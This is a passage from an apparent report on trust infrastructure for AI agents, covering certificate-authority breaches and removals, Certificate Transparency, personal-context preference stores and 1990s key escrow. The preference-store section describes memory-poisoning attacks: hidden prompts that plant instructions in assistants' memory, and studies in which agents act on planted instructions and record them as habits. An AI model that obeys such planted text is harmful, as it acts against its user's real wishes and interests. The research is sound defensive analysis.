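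At a press conference in the middle of the night, the Dutch interior minister announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar. The state took over the company's operations. DigiNotar's certificates supported a login service for citizens, vehicle registration and property records, so removing them affected people who had never heard of the company. IEEE Spectrum described the official advice to the country's 17 million people as basically a return to pen and paper, and lawyers had to file court documents on paper.

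According to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011), most Dutch government websites nearly shut down. The government asked Microsoft to delay a Windows security update for a week while officials checked their systems. A foreign software company could thus decide how long the government had to replace its certificates, and every week of delay left other users exposed.

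A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20, about three weeks after its parent company predicted that the breach would have minimal impact on the certificate business. DigiNotar had passed its periodic audits. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, blames the scale of the disaster partly on weak oversight and the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage. The government had made one company's certificates essential to its services without preparing to replace them quickly.

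### Authorities too widely used to drop at once

Comodo survived its own breach. On March 15, 2011, an intruder obtained nine false certificates, for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype, through the account of a partner company that checked applicants for Comodo. Comodo found the certificates almost immediately through an internal check, revoked them and told browser makers. A week later, Mozilla blocked the nine individually in a Firefox update.

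Mozilla considered advising users to stop trusting Comodo, but feared this would break a significant part of the legitimate web. It could not block a single intermediate certificate either, because Comodo had signed the certificates directly with a root key that had also signed about 85,000 others. Alden (2011), writing for Comodo, announced that the company had taken all such checks back from its partners. At least one participant in the discussion still wanted Comodo removed from the list of trusted authorities.

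Comodo was much larger than DigiNotar, but it had also behaved better, so we can't tell from these two cases alone how much size mattered. One commenter on Mozilla's DigiNotar post defended keeping Comodo, arguing that removing it would teach authorities to hide their mistakes.

Symantec is a better test because it was large and had a poor record. It had issued many certificates that broke industry rules, and had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight even though it knew their security was deficient. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes these failures as part of a pattern over several years. A public post drew attention to the latest of these certificates in January 2017, but Chrome did not finish removing Symantec until October 2018. In the meantime, Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

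The schedule for distrusting Symantec certificates was too fast for some websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use* reports that 3.5% of the million most popular sites still used affected certificates in July 2018. The figure had fallen but was still well above 1% when Mozilla postponed its own deadline, according to its post *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*. DigiCert was offering free replacements at the time. Mozilla accepted some extra risk to users because enforcing the deadline would have cut them off from more than 10,000 popular sites.

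Entrust's removal in 2024 was less disruptive. Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, had had persistent problems since 2020, according to Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024). Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced in June that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates, and the change took effect on November 12. Existing certificates worked until they expired, so websites only had to choose another authority at their next renewal. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust's head, Wilkinson, expressed disappointment but wrote that the company understood what had led to the decision.

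| Authority | What went wrong | What browser makers did |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | At least 531 false certificates, which it did not report to browser makers | Removed it within about ten days |
| Comodo, 2011 | Nine false certificates, which it reported within about a day | Blocked the nine and kept Comodo |
| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Years of rule-breaking and poor oversight of partners | Phased it out over more than a year |
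| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated failures to follow the rules | Rejected new certificates and let old ones expire |

Symantec's size delayed its removal by browser makers but did not prevent it. Its size may also have attracted customers. In the early 2010s, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo had issued about three quarters of the certificates on the public web. Browser makers would hesitate to drop such a large authority overnight. A cautious website owner therefore had a reason to choose one of the three even if a smaller authority was more secure, and each owner who did so made that authority harder to drop.

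### How Certificate Transparency works

Google could catch the false Google certificate because it controlled the browser. Certificate Transparency, which engineers developed after the DigiNotar breach, gives every domain owner a chance to find false certificates. It relies on transparency logs, public records that operators can add to but cannot secretly alter. A certificate now goes through these steps:

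1. The authority sends a nearly finished version of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to its record within a set time, usually a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
4. Each log adds the certificate and publishes a newly signed fingerprint of its whole record.
5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks for timestamps from at least two logs and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
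6. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert a domain's owner to any certificate with its name on it.

The fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For a log containing four certificates, A to D, with H as the hash function, the calculation is:

```
ab   = H(H(A), H(B))
cd   = H(H(C), H(D))
root = H(ab, cd)
```

To prove that C is in the log, the operator only has to supply H(D) and ab. The person checking computes H(C), combines it with H(D) to get cd, combines that with ab, and compares the result with the signed root. If the operator had left C out or changed a letter in it, the roots would differ. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's in the same order, so an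 operator who deletes an entry cannot produce a valid proof.

A dishonest log operator could still show different records to different people, who would discover this only by comparing the signed roots they had received. Browsers also generally accept a log's promise to include a certificate without asking for proof of inclusion on each visit, partly because the request would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Requiring promises from two logs makes it harder for one bad operator to hide a certificate.

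If browsers had required Certificate Transparency in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to log the false Google certificate or have browsers reject it. Google could have seen the logged certificate within about a day of its issue on July 10, but detection actually took seven weeks. Certificate Transparency doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, though, and an attacker can do serious harm in a day.

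The logs also made it easier to remove authorities gradually. If a browser rejects only certificates issued after a certain date, a dishonest authority can backdate new ones. Part of Mozilla's block on DigiNotar had this weakness because it relied on issue dates that an intruder with enough access might have forged. Chrome's cutoff for Entrust instead used the logs' timestamps, which Entrust could not backdate on its own.

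### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into network addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. Fina entered them in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice for a year and a half.

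Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the unauthorized certificates because it operates transparency logs and provides a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists three failures in its monitoring of its own names. The system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, it lacked adequate filters, and Cloudflare had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review by hand. Because of the noise, the company had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

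Outsiders found the certificates in early September 2025. Cloudflare misfiled two reports sent through its program for reporting security flaws. It began to respond only after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public Mozilla mailing list. Microsoft blocked them about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems. It also said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. To use one of the certificates, an attacker would have needed its private key and a way to divert traffic, such as by hijacking the routes that carry data between networks (Unmitigated Risk, 2025). Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had done this.

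The danger was also limited because Apple, Google and Mozilla did not include Fina in their default root lists. Microsoft did, so software that relied on its list would have accepted the certificates. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be logged, so Cloudflare was lucky that Fina logged the mistaken certificates.

If a company that runs a log can miss twelve entries, the startup behind Ana's travel agent is unlikely to do better on its own. The startup would probably pay a monitoring service and then have to trust that service to notice a false key and reach someone who could act on it.

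### Shorter certificate lives

A false certificate that nobody notices works until it expires. Even when one is revoked, the revocation often has little effect because browsers don't learn of it. Each of the Fina certificates was valid for a year. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage, but authorities long resisted them. In 2019 they voted down a limit of about 13 months in the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules. Apple imposed that limit anyway by making its products reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020 onward.

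In April 2025 the Forum agreed, with no votes against, to further cuts in the maximum life of new certificates. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Some authorities already go much further, such as Let's Encrypt, which offers certificates that last about six days.

Shorter certificate lifetimes would also weaken the protection that large authorities get from their size. If every certificate lasted at most 47 days, a browser maker could reject an authority's new certificates and let the old ones expire within seven weeks, without cutting off any website that renewed with another authority. Websites would need to automate their renewals, which would also have helped the many that ignored the Symantec deadline.

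The drawback is that websites depend on their authority more often. A site that renews a 47-day certificate two weeks before it expires can keep working through an outage of up to two weeks at the authority, while a site with a six-day certificate has only a few days to spare. Agent credentials as short-lived as the NANDA index's would need issuers much more reliable than a certificate authority, or a second issuer for each agent.

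### Who would discipline an agent registry?

Some agents already depend on the certificate system, because Web Bot Auth keys and A2A Agent Cards are hosted on ordinary websites. If an attacker had a false certificate for the startup's domain and could divert the airline's connection, he could give the airline his own key in place of the agent's. Repairs to the certificate system also help protect these agents.

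A new registry could copy several of those repairs. It could log each key before airlines accept it, so the startup can check for false entries under its agent's name. Airlines could also accept each registry only for certain names, so a breach at one would not affect every agent. The web never properly adopted such limits for its public authorities, and they would be easier to introduce before thousands of services depend on unrestricted registries.

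The analogy is weaker for the claims that a registry certifies. An ordinary web certificate shows that someone controlled a domain, which software can test in seconds. An agent registry may also have to establish which company is responsible for an agent, or whether the agent acts for Ana. If a swindler registers "Lisbon Travel Helper" with forged company papers, the log will record the entry, and no existing owner will receive an alert because the name is new.

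The greatest difference is who can punish a bad registry. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar because they controlled the root lists and could update software on hundreds of millions of devices. *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller, 2023) treats this arrangement as private governance. Governments were mostly observers, and the Dutch government had to ask a company for more time.

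No company yet has this position for agents in general. Cloudflare comes closest for websites that use its default list. Microsoft can set rules for agents inside its customers' organizations, and Mastercard can do so for payments on its network. An airline may use all three and still keep its own list. Because control is divided, no one company can exclude an agent everywhere, but a registry as badly run as DigiNotar could remain for years on lists that nobody updates. The Symantec case suggests this danger is real, since thousands of popular websites failed to replace their certificates despite months of warnings and a free alternative. Airlines and hotels would probably need someone else to maintain their lists.

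Whoever does this will face the same objection as Mozilla. Ken Dawber, commenting on Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement, complained that one organization was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". Veditz replied that no authority has a right to be on Mozilla's list and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. This answers the objection for users but not for website owners, who can't choose their visitors' browsers. The startup would have the same problem because it can't choose which list a hotel uses.

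Power remained concentrated under Certificate Transparency. A handful of organizations, including Google and Cloudflare, run the logs, and browser makers decide which logs count. Google makes the most popular browser, maintains that browser's list of trusted root certificates, runs logs and owns a certificate authority. The system makes an authority's mistakes much easier to see, but it relies on another small group to respond to them.

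Having several list keepers helped in the Fina case, because three of the four main lists had left Fina out. But it does little to protect an authority from unfair removal. Website owners want their sites to work in every browser, so few would buy a certificate that Chrome rejects, even if Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla accept it. An agent that needs approval from several list keepers would be just as vulnerable to a refusal by the largest. Public reasons for removal and a right of appeal would therefore matter even if the list keepers competed.

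## Preference stores and the exposure of personal context

A preference store may hold nothing that lets a thief log in anywhere, but it can hold facts about Ana, such as her medical history, that remain true and harmful to reveal for the rest of her life. After a breach, a certificate authority can issue new certificates and a permission broker can ask its users for new tokens, but a preference store can't replace the facts it exposed. Agents also treat the store's entries as Ana's own wishes, so anyone who can change them can steer her agents without stealing a credential.

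### One request through the Human Context Protocol

*Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Human Context Protocol. The protocol would store a person's preferences, written in ordinary language, in a layer that the person controls and that different AI systems can consult with permission. Shah and colleagues built a prototype, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab aims to produce a reference implementation. The protocol is still a design and has no record of use by millions of people.

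Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes the parts. It reports on a workshop that the university institute organized with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business. For Ana's trip, a request would go roughly like this:

1. Her agent asks for whatever it needs to choose a flight to Lisbon, and attaches a token. The request alone reveals that Ana is traveling, and perhaps when.
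2. The authorization service checks that the token is valid and covers travel preferences. It doesn't need to read the preferences, but its operator can see which agents Ana uses and what kinds of information each may have.
3. The context router searches the memory store for entries within that scope, selects the ones the task needs and removes unrelated details. It has to read both the request and the entries, so its operator can connect this particular trip with Ana's need for a wheelchair.
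4. The memory store supplies the entries. It holds everything Ana's agents have saved, in readable text, with the date, source, category and confidence of each entry.
5. The audit log records which agent accessed which entries and when. Ana can use it to check on her agents, but frequent requests for her medication list would suggest an illness to anyone who reads the log.
6. The agent receives only Ana's preferred departure times, her price limit and her need for a wheelchair.

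If one company runs every part, it can learn all of this.

Agents can also add entries. Under the workshop's design, a new entry starts as a candidate labeled with its source, and a maintenance step merges duplicates and resolves conflicts. Stanford HAI wants the store to keep what Ana said separate from what a model inferred about her, and to let her see and correct the inferences. For example, Ana may have mentioned only the wheelchair, but a model might guess a diagnosis from her calendar. The store could then hold a sensitive and possibly wrong claim that she never made.

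### What revocation can't undo

Suppose the agent compares fares at five airlines and tells each of them about the wheelchair. Ana can revoke the agent's access to the store, but the airlines still have the information. Stanford HAI wants safety to depend on controls the system can enforce rather than on recipients' promises. Those controls no longer apply once the agent has shared the information, so Ana then has to rely on the airlines' promises.

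Exposures of stored AI conversations have the same problem. Together AI could cancel its leaked credential but not retrieve the customer prompts an outsider had downloaded. Moltbook closed its open database, but anyone who had already copied its private conversations would still have them. A person's conversations with an assistant may be more revealing than either. Stanford HAI points out that people tell chatbots about health problems and career doubts that they would never type into a search box.

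Ana may not even be able to delete an entry from the store itself. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of giving an agent memory. In 100 scenarios, a user asked the agent to forget a fact. A request counted as a success only if the agent had known the fact beforehand and no longer revealed it afterward. MilaMem, the researchers' prototype, succeeded 47% of the time and a system called Letta 19%. The other three never succeeded, partly because the test setup gave them no way to act on a request in everyday language. Requests to correct a fact worked less than 4% of the time in every system.

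MilaMem also keeps a raw log, and "deleting" a memory only hides it from searches, so an intruder who reached the log might still find it. Never storing the information is safer. When the researchers had a language model screen new entries against instructions such as not to retain health information, MilaMem later recalled at most 16% of the forbidden facts, compared with up to 100% without screening. With screening, it also lost about 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep.

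### False entries that look like Ana's own wishes

An altered preference keeps working after the attacker has left, whereas a thief with a stolen token has to use it, and each use may attract attention. If someone adds an entry saying that Ana always flies with a certain airline, every agent that consults the store may choose that airline. The tokens are genuine, the bookings are within scope, and the log shows Ana's agents following what appears to be her preference.

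An intruder or a dishonest employee could edit the store directly. An outsider may be able to alter it without breaking in, by planting claims in emails, web pages or documents that agents read and sometimes save as facts about the user. This is called memory poisoning.

Ordinary businesses already try to plant instructions in AI assistants' memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 examples from 31 companies, including a seller of security products and businesses in health, finance and law. The companies put buttons on web pages that offered to summarize the page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and whether they worked varied by assistant and over time.

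Laboratory tests give a better idea of how often poisoning succeeds. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false claims about the user in documents they gave to six language models. They measured whether the model saved the claim, whether a later conversation retrieved it, and whether the model then acted on it.

When the models managed their own memory, they saved false claims about the user, such as their preferences or beliefs, 64% to 99.8% of the time. For claims meant to change an agent's later actions, the range was 6.5% to 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both kinds best. If a later task was related to the false memory, the system nearly always retrieved it, and agents then acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. Unrelated tasks rarely triggered it. Across all stages combined, attacks on related agent tasks succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the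 model.

One comparison in this experiment supports keeping the store separate from the assistant. When a second program watched the conversation and decided what to save, it saved fewer of the false claims than the assistant did. This held for all six models and both kinds of claim, although the difference was negligible for Claude's agent tasks. Stricter instructions to the model also helped, but unevenly. One set cut the rate for Kimi-K2.6 to about 6%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 65%.

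In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted instruction would affect an agent's later tasks. Each agent used one of five memory systems and completed series of tasks such as banking and travel planning. The instruction appeared once, in something the agent read during an early task. It changed the agent's behavior in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tailored the wording to each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%. Some agents carried out the instruction and then saved a record of having done so, which made the action look like an established habit.

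These agents started with empty memories, whereas Ana's store might contain years of entries. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test after loading about 48 earlier conversations. Competing with many harmless memories, the planted instruction affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none in Letta. But in the worst system it still changed at least one task in 45% of the series, and even one changed task could do serious harm if it were a bank transfer. The weaker effect also supports *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which cautions that an earlier attack with a reported success rate above 70% on most datasets was tested under largely idealized conditions.

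When the test mixed different kinds of work, an instruction planted during one kind influenced another in four of the five systems. A shared preference store could likewise pass a false entry from a careless shopping agent to Ana's travel agent. Goel and colleagues observe that if each agent must protect the user's information, that information is only as safe as the least careful agent keeps it. They want the memory system to treat every agent as untrusted and do the screening itself. In their tests, screening entries before storage and screening them again at retrieval each improved resistance to poisoning. Centralizing the store thus lets a false entry reach more agents, but it also allows entries to be screened in one place.

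### How much to tell the airline

The context router can also do harm when every entry is true. It should release only what a task requires, but nobody has written down what each task requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this "the semantic boundary problem". For example, the airline needs to know about the wheelchair, but whoever prints the conference's name badges doesn't. If a rule always hid health information, the airline wouldn't know either, and Ana would be stranded at the gate.

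Goel and colleagues gave agents 729 tasks that involved writing a message to someone else. The agent's memory contained personal details, only some of which were suitable for the recipient. With each of five memory systems, agents revealed at least one unsuitable detail in 58% to 72% of the tasks. HippoRAG 2 produced the most helpful answers but also leaked details in the most tasks. An agent with no memory gave an answer that was both helpful and free of leaks 33% of the time, more often than an agent using any of the five systems.

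The researchers then had a language model check each memory that MilaMem retrieved and withhold sensitive ones unless the task clearly needed them. Leaks fell from 58% of tasks to 32%, and answers that were both helpful and leak-free rose from 31% to 46%. The share of helpful answers fell by only five percentage points, which is a good trade. But a router that still leaks information in almost a third of these tasks is not ready to handle medical histories.

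*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems by giving models fictional profiles with more than 100 personal attributes each. The same attribute may be essential for one task but improper to share in another. For example, a bank considering a loan should not see the applicant's medical history (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026). Leading models tested on *CIMemories* had attribute-level violation rates of up to 69%.

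Training can reduce improper disclosure. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model, tested on the CIMemories profiles, improperly revealed about 26% of attributes at least once over 48 tasks. A new training method kept the figure below 5%. The result matters for the choice of operator, because a small model might run on Ana's own device.

The recipient can make the router's job harder by requesting more data than it needs. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 openly available models as personal agents dealing with platforms whose interests differed from the user's. The platform's data requests and the user's consent rules affected the agents' behavior more than the platform's ranking of offers did. Adding a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap between these models and a simple agent that followed fixed rules. For the most sensitive categories, Ana may therefore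 be better off with a fixed rule that requires her approval before each release, even if giving it becomes tedious.

### Who should keep the store

The AI company that provides Ana's agent is the most convenient operator. It already receives her conversations, so she doesn't have to enter anything twice or trust another company. *PromptPET* (2026) contrasts the agent's provider with a browser's maker, which normally takes no part in what the user does on a page. An AI agent works better when its user reveals more. The provider may use the information for training, share it with other services, or keep it for safety reviews after the user deletes it.

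The provider also gains a way to keep Ana as a customer. After three years, its agent knows which flights she hates and how she writes to her employer, while a competitor's agent would have to start from nothing. The companies best placed to build these stores also benefit most from making them hard to leave. Stanford HAI's report warns that "centralized, proprietary context" is dangerous because of this lock-in. It predicts that if a handful of leading AI companies control the memory layer, switching will become harder, schools and clinics will end up renting access to information about their own users, and people will see even less of what companies know about them.

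A right to download the data only partly solves this. A new agent can do little with a file of old chat logs unless both companies record preferences, with their dates and sources, in a common format. In *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, Shah, South and colleagues argue that a shared, user-owned store would make switching easier and increase competition. That is plausible, but it depends on the large providers agreeing to read from a store they don't control.

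An independent store could serve agents from several providers and give each one only what a task needs. The providers would still receive some of the information, since whatever the router releases reaches the model. The store's operator would also be a new party that can read almost everything, and could lock customers in by the same means unless the store supported a common format.

The earlier estimates of shared risk look worse for such an operator than for a permission broker. A broker that discovers a theft early can revoke the stolen tokens, but early discovery helps much less with ten million stolen health notes, which thieves can sell or use for years. This is a strong reason to divide preference stores into smaller ones, or at least to encrypt them with keys that customers hold so that the operator cannot read them.

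The third option is to keep the store on Ana's own device. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes a "user-held" model, in which each person's data sits in a separate environment that only that person can access by default, so breaking into one would expose only one person. The idea is older than AI agents. Solid, a project started by web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, lets people keep their data in personal "pods" and give applications revocable permission to use it.

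Few people adopted pods, which Stanford HAI attributes to the trouble of hosting one's own, a shortage of applications and other supporting services, and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language. Earlier personal data stores also required people to keep adding information deliberately, which most won't do for long, and entries went out of date. The workshop's report argues that language models change this, since an agent can record a preference when Ana mentions it and she can correct it in a sentence. She may still not want to maintain a server, so the hosting problem remains unless phones and computers come with the store built in.

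Running the router on a device is also difficult. Most memory systems send their contents to a cloud model for summarizing and filtering, which defeats much of the purpose of storing them locally. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a store meant to avoid this, which collects a person's browsing history and offers it to agents at three levels of detail. In a travel-planning test, sharing only broad categories of interest achieved 97.2% of the full history's personalization score, which suggests that agents often ask for far more than they need. But Puda still used a cloud model to choose the categories, because the task was too large for many current on-device models. Broad categories also wouldn't help with the wheelchair, because the airline needs exact details about it.

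A local store has practical weaknesses too. Ana's agent can't consult it overnight if her laptop is off, and if she loses a phone she hasn't backed up, she loses the preferences stored on it. A local store also doesn't prevent memory poisoning, since the false entries arrive through the emails and web pages her agent reads.

Ana can keep her personal information in more than one place. Her AI provider or an independent store could hold her dislike of early flights, since leaking it would do little harm. Her health information could stay on her device, where a small local model or a fixed rule would ask her permission before each release. Stanford HAI suggests a similar design, in which local models handle sensitive operations and call on larger ones only with the user's explicit permission.

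## Key escrow and access for authorities

A rule that requires asking Ana before releasing her health information protects her from careless agents, but a police officer investigating her would want her records without her knowledge. In the 1990s the US government tried to guarantee such access to encrypted phone calls through key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key so that someone else can use it later. The system never came into wide use, but the dispute over it raised questions that now apply to brokers and preference stores, because they also have access to other people's secrets and authorities may want to use that access.

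### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls. US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip. Blaze (2011) recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T recalled the original device and sold a version with the new chip, and that the government agreed to buy many of them. Nobody had to use Clipper, but manufacturers could export products that contained it, whereas most strong encryption needed the same kind of license as weapons.

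The chip encrypted each call with a new session key that the two phones agreed on. It also contained a permanent device key, a serial number and a "family key" that all the chips shared. In *Key Escrowing Today*, Denning and Smid describe how the government kept copies of the device keys. Smid managed the escrow program, and Denning was one of the outside experts who reviewed it.

When a secure facility programmed a chip, it split the device key into two components. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept one, and a division of the Treasury kept the other. Real keys had 80 bits, but four are enough to show the method:

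```
NIST's component        0110
Treasury's component    1101
Device key              1011
```

Each digit of the device key is 1 where the two components differ and 0 where they match. Someone who has only one component learns nothing about the key, because the other could be anything.

At the start of a call, each chip sent the other a 128-bit access field. It contained the session key encrypted with the device key (80 bits), the serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short value for detecting changes to the field. The chip then encrypted the whole field with the family key. To listen to a call, investigators would do the following:

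1. They get legal authority for a wiretap, then intercept the call and its access field.
2. A special decryption machine opens the field with the family key and reads the serial number. The session key inside is still encrypted.
3. The investigators send the serial number to both agencies and certify their legal authority. A government attorney working on the case confirms it.
4. Officers from the two agencies bring their components to the machine, which combines them into the device key.
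5. The machine uses the device key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.
6. By the end of the authorized period, the investigators erase the device key from the machine and send both agencies a confirmation.

In 1994 the agencies kept the components on floppy disks in safes, and officers had to carry them to the machine. The government planned to replace this with an electronic system that would let investigators decrypt calls within two hours of presenting their certification.

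### Blaze's false access fields

Investigators could decrypt a call only if the phones sent genuine access fields. A Clipper chip therefore did not decrypt anything until it had received a valid field from the other phone. But it didn't have the other chip's device key, so it could check only the field's checksum, not whether the field contained the real session key.

Blaze was a researcher at AT&T when the NSA gave him a prototype encryption card with a related chip and let him publish what he found. In 1994 he showed that the 16-bit checksum was too short, because a random field had about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A program could try random fields on its own chip until one passed, then send that field with a message. The recipient's chip would decrypt the message normally, but investigators who opened the field would find a meaningless number instead of the session key.

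Denning and Smid estimated that, at about 26 tries a second, finding a false field would take 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for phone calls, because AT&T's device stopped waiting if a valid field didn't arrive quickly, but it would work for email. They expected later cards to pause or lock after too many failed tries. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average to about five years at the same speed, but the 128-bit field had no room for one.

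The flaw in Clipper's checksum let people use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access, though it didn't expose anyone's messages. The NSA had kept the cipher secret to prevent such use. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even with a better checksum, because the growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers and Clipper needed special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. Only AT&T produced a full product based on Clipper.

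### Why splitting the key did not settle the dispute

Dividing each key between two agencies protected it from a single corrupt official or a burglary at one office. But nearly all the companies and individuals who commented on the standard opposed it, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected 225 of these 298 comments, so they don't represent public opinion, but they include objections that dividing the keys didn't address.

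Some commenters said the government could not be an independent escrow agent. NIST and the Treasury were both part of the executive branch, as were the federal investigators who would request the keys, and the Treasury had its own law enforcement agency, the Secret Service. NIST replied that choosing the agents was the attorney general's job and was separate from the technical standard.

The two agencies would also have relied on the same certification from the same investigators, so a forged or unlawful request that fooled one would probably have fooled the other. Against such requests, the scheme was closer to having a single operator than two independent ones.

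The protection also ended when investigators used the key, because the decryption machine then held the whole device key. That key could decrypt every call the chip had encrypted, including calls recorded before the wiretap began. The agencies had to rely on the investigators to use the key only for authorized calls and then erase it.

No way of dividing the keys could satisfy people who thought the government should not have this access at all. Others distrusted a secret cipher that only a few invited experts could inspect.

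### Abelson and colleagues' argument

By 1997 the government was promoting "key recovery", under which private companies could hold the keys. Eleven computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze, responded with a report that they updated a year later. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) argues that most of the danger came from what governments required, regardless of who held the keys or how many companies shared the work. Governments wanted to read encrypted communications and stored files without the owner's knowledge, usually within two hours of a request, at any time of day.

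Key recovery gives an intruder another way to get the plaintext, the readable version of a message. Without it, two phones can agree on a session key and destroy it when the call ends. Someone who steals a key later cannot decrypt a recording of that call, a property called forward secrecy. Key recovery gives up this property because someone has to keep the means of decrypting old calls. It also hides each use of the recovered key from its owner, who has the strongest reason to notice misuse.

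The companies holding the keys would become valuable targets. Every message would have to indicate where investigators could find its key, which would also help thieves find it. In some commercial products, users' software encrypted every recoverable key with a single key belonging to the recovery company, so anyone who stole that key could expose all the others.

Employees could also misuse their access for money, under blackmail or out of political conviction, and a government might use its access to help its own country's companies. Abelson and colleagues accept that splitting keys can reduce these risks, but estimate that it at least doubles the recovery companies' costs. The companies would also need a system that reassembles the keys fast enough to meet the two-hour deadline, and attackers could target that system.

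The authors thought the plan's scale would make mistakes inevitable. More than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies might request keys, and foreign agencies would want access too. For each request, the recovery company would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, and then deliver the right key securely. With only two hours to respond, it might not have time to resolve doubts about a request. Anyone who obtained an officer's signing key could forge requests for more keys.

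A worldwide key escrow system would be expensive because it would need trained staff around the clock, secure equipment and government inspectors. NIST expected even Clipper's escrow system, which was voluntary and had only two escrow agents, to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Users of a worldwide system would share the cost even if they never needed to recover a key. A recovery company would also have to remain able to decrypt messages for years, during which it might go bankrupt or be sold to a competitor.

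Supporters of key recovery said businesses needed it too. The report answers that businesses need something much simpler:

| | What a business usually needs | What governments wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stored files it cannot replace | Stored files and live communications |
| Who recovers the key | Staff who know the owner | An outside company or agency |
| Does the owner know? | Yes, and the owner often asks for it | No |
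| Speed | Rarely urgent | Within about two hours, day or night |
| Coverage | Wherever the business finds it useful | All encryption |

A business can keep a spare key in a bank's safe-deposit box. Key recovery isn't needed for encrypted calls or signatures, because callers can call again if a call fails, and the owner of a lost signature key can revoke it and create another.

The argument is strongest against the full set of government requirements and weaker against a system that is slower, covers fewer people or notifies the owner of each use. The report doesn't estimate how often key recovery would fail and deliberately leaves out its benefits to the police, so it can't show that key recovery would do more harm than good. It argues that supporters should have to show that the benefits are greater.

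### What "Keys Under Doormats" added

The US government abandoned its push for key escrow around 2000. Fifteen years later, FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron were again calling for guaranteed access to encrypted messages. Most of the original authors returned to the subject in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper repeats their warnings about concentrated targets, insiders, complexity and cost, and their argument that the demand for quick access makes it impractical to split keys or store them offline.

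Their warning about forward secrecy was now more urgent because companies were widely adopting it. They also identified a newer conflict between key escrow and authenticated encryption, which uses one key to hide a message and prove that nobody has changed it. An escrow company with a copy of that key could forge messages as well as read them.

The 2015 article also gave much more attention to jurisdiction. If a British developer's messaging app has users in China, should the Chinese police have access to their messages? French and German companies would have little reason to use systems that the US government could open. The article suggests that these legal conflicts may be the greatest obstacle to giving authorities access.

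### Wiretapping systems turned against their users

Governments never required key escrow on a large scale, so nobody can test these predictions on a working system. The closest evidence comes from the systems phone companies use for lawful wiretaps.

Vodafone Greece was the country's largest mobile phone company. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that an upgrade in early 2003 added a wiretapping function to its switches, the computers that connect calls. The function could copy a call to a second line for the police. But Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing wiretaps, which would have recorded every authorized wiretap and allowed an audit to find any unauthorized ones.

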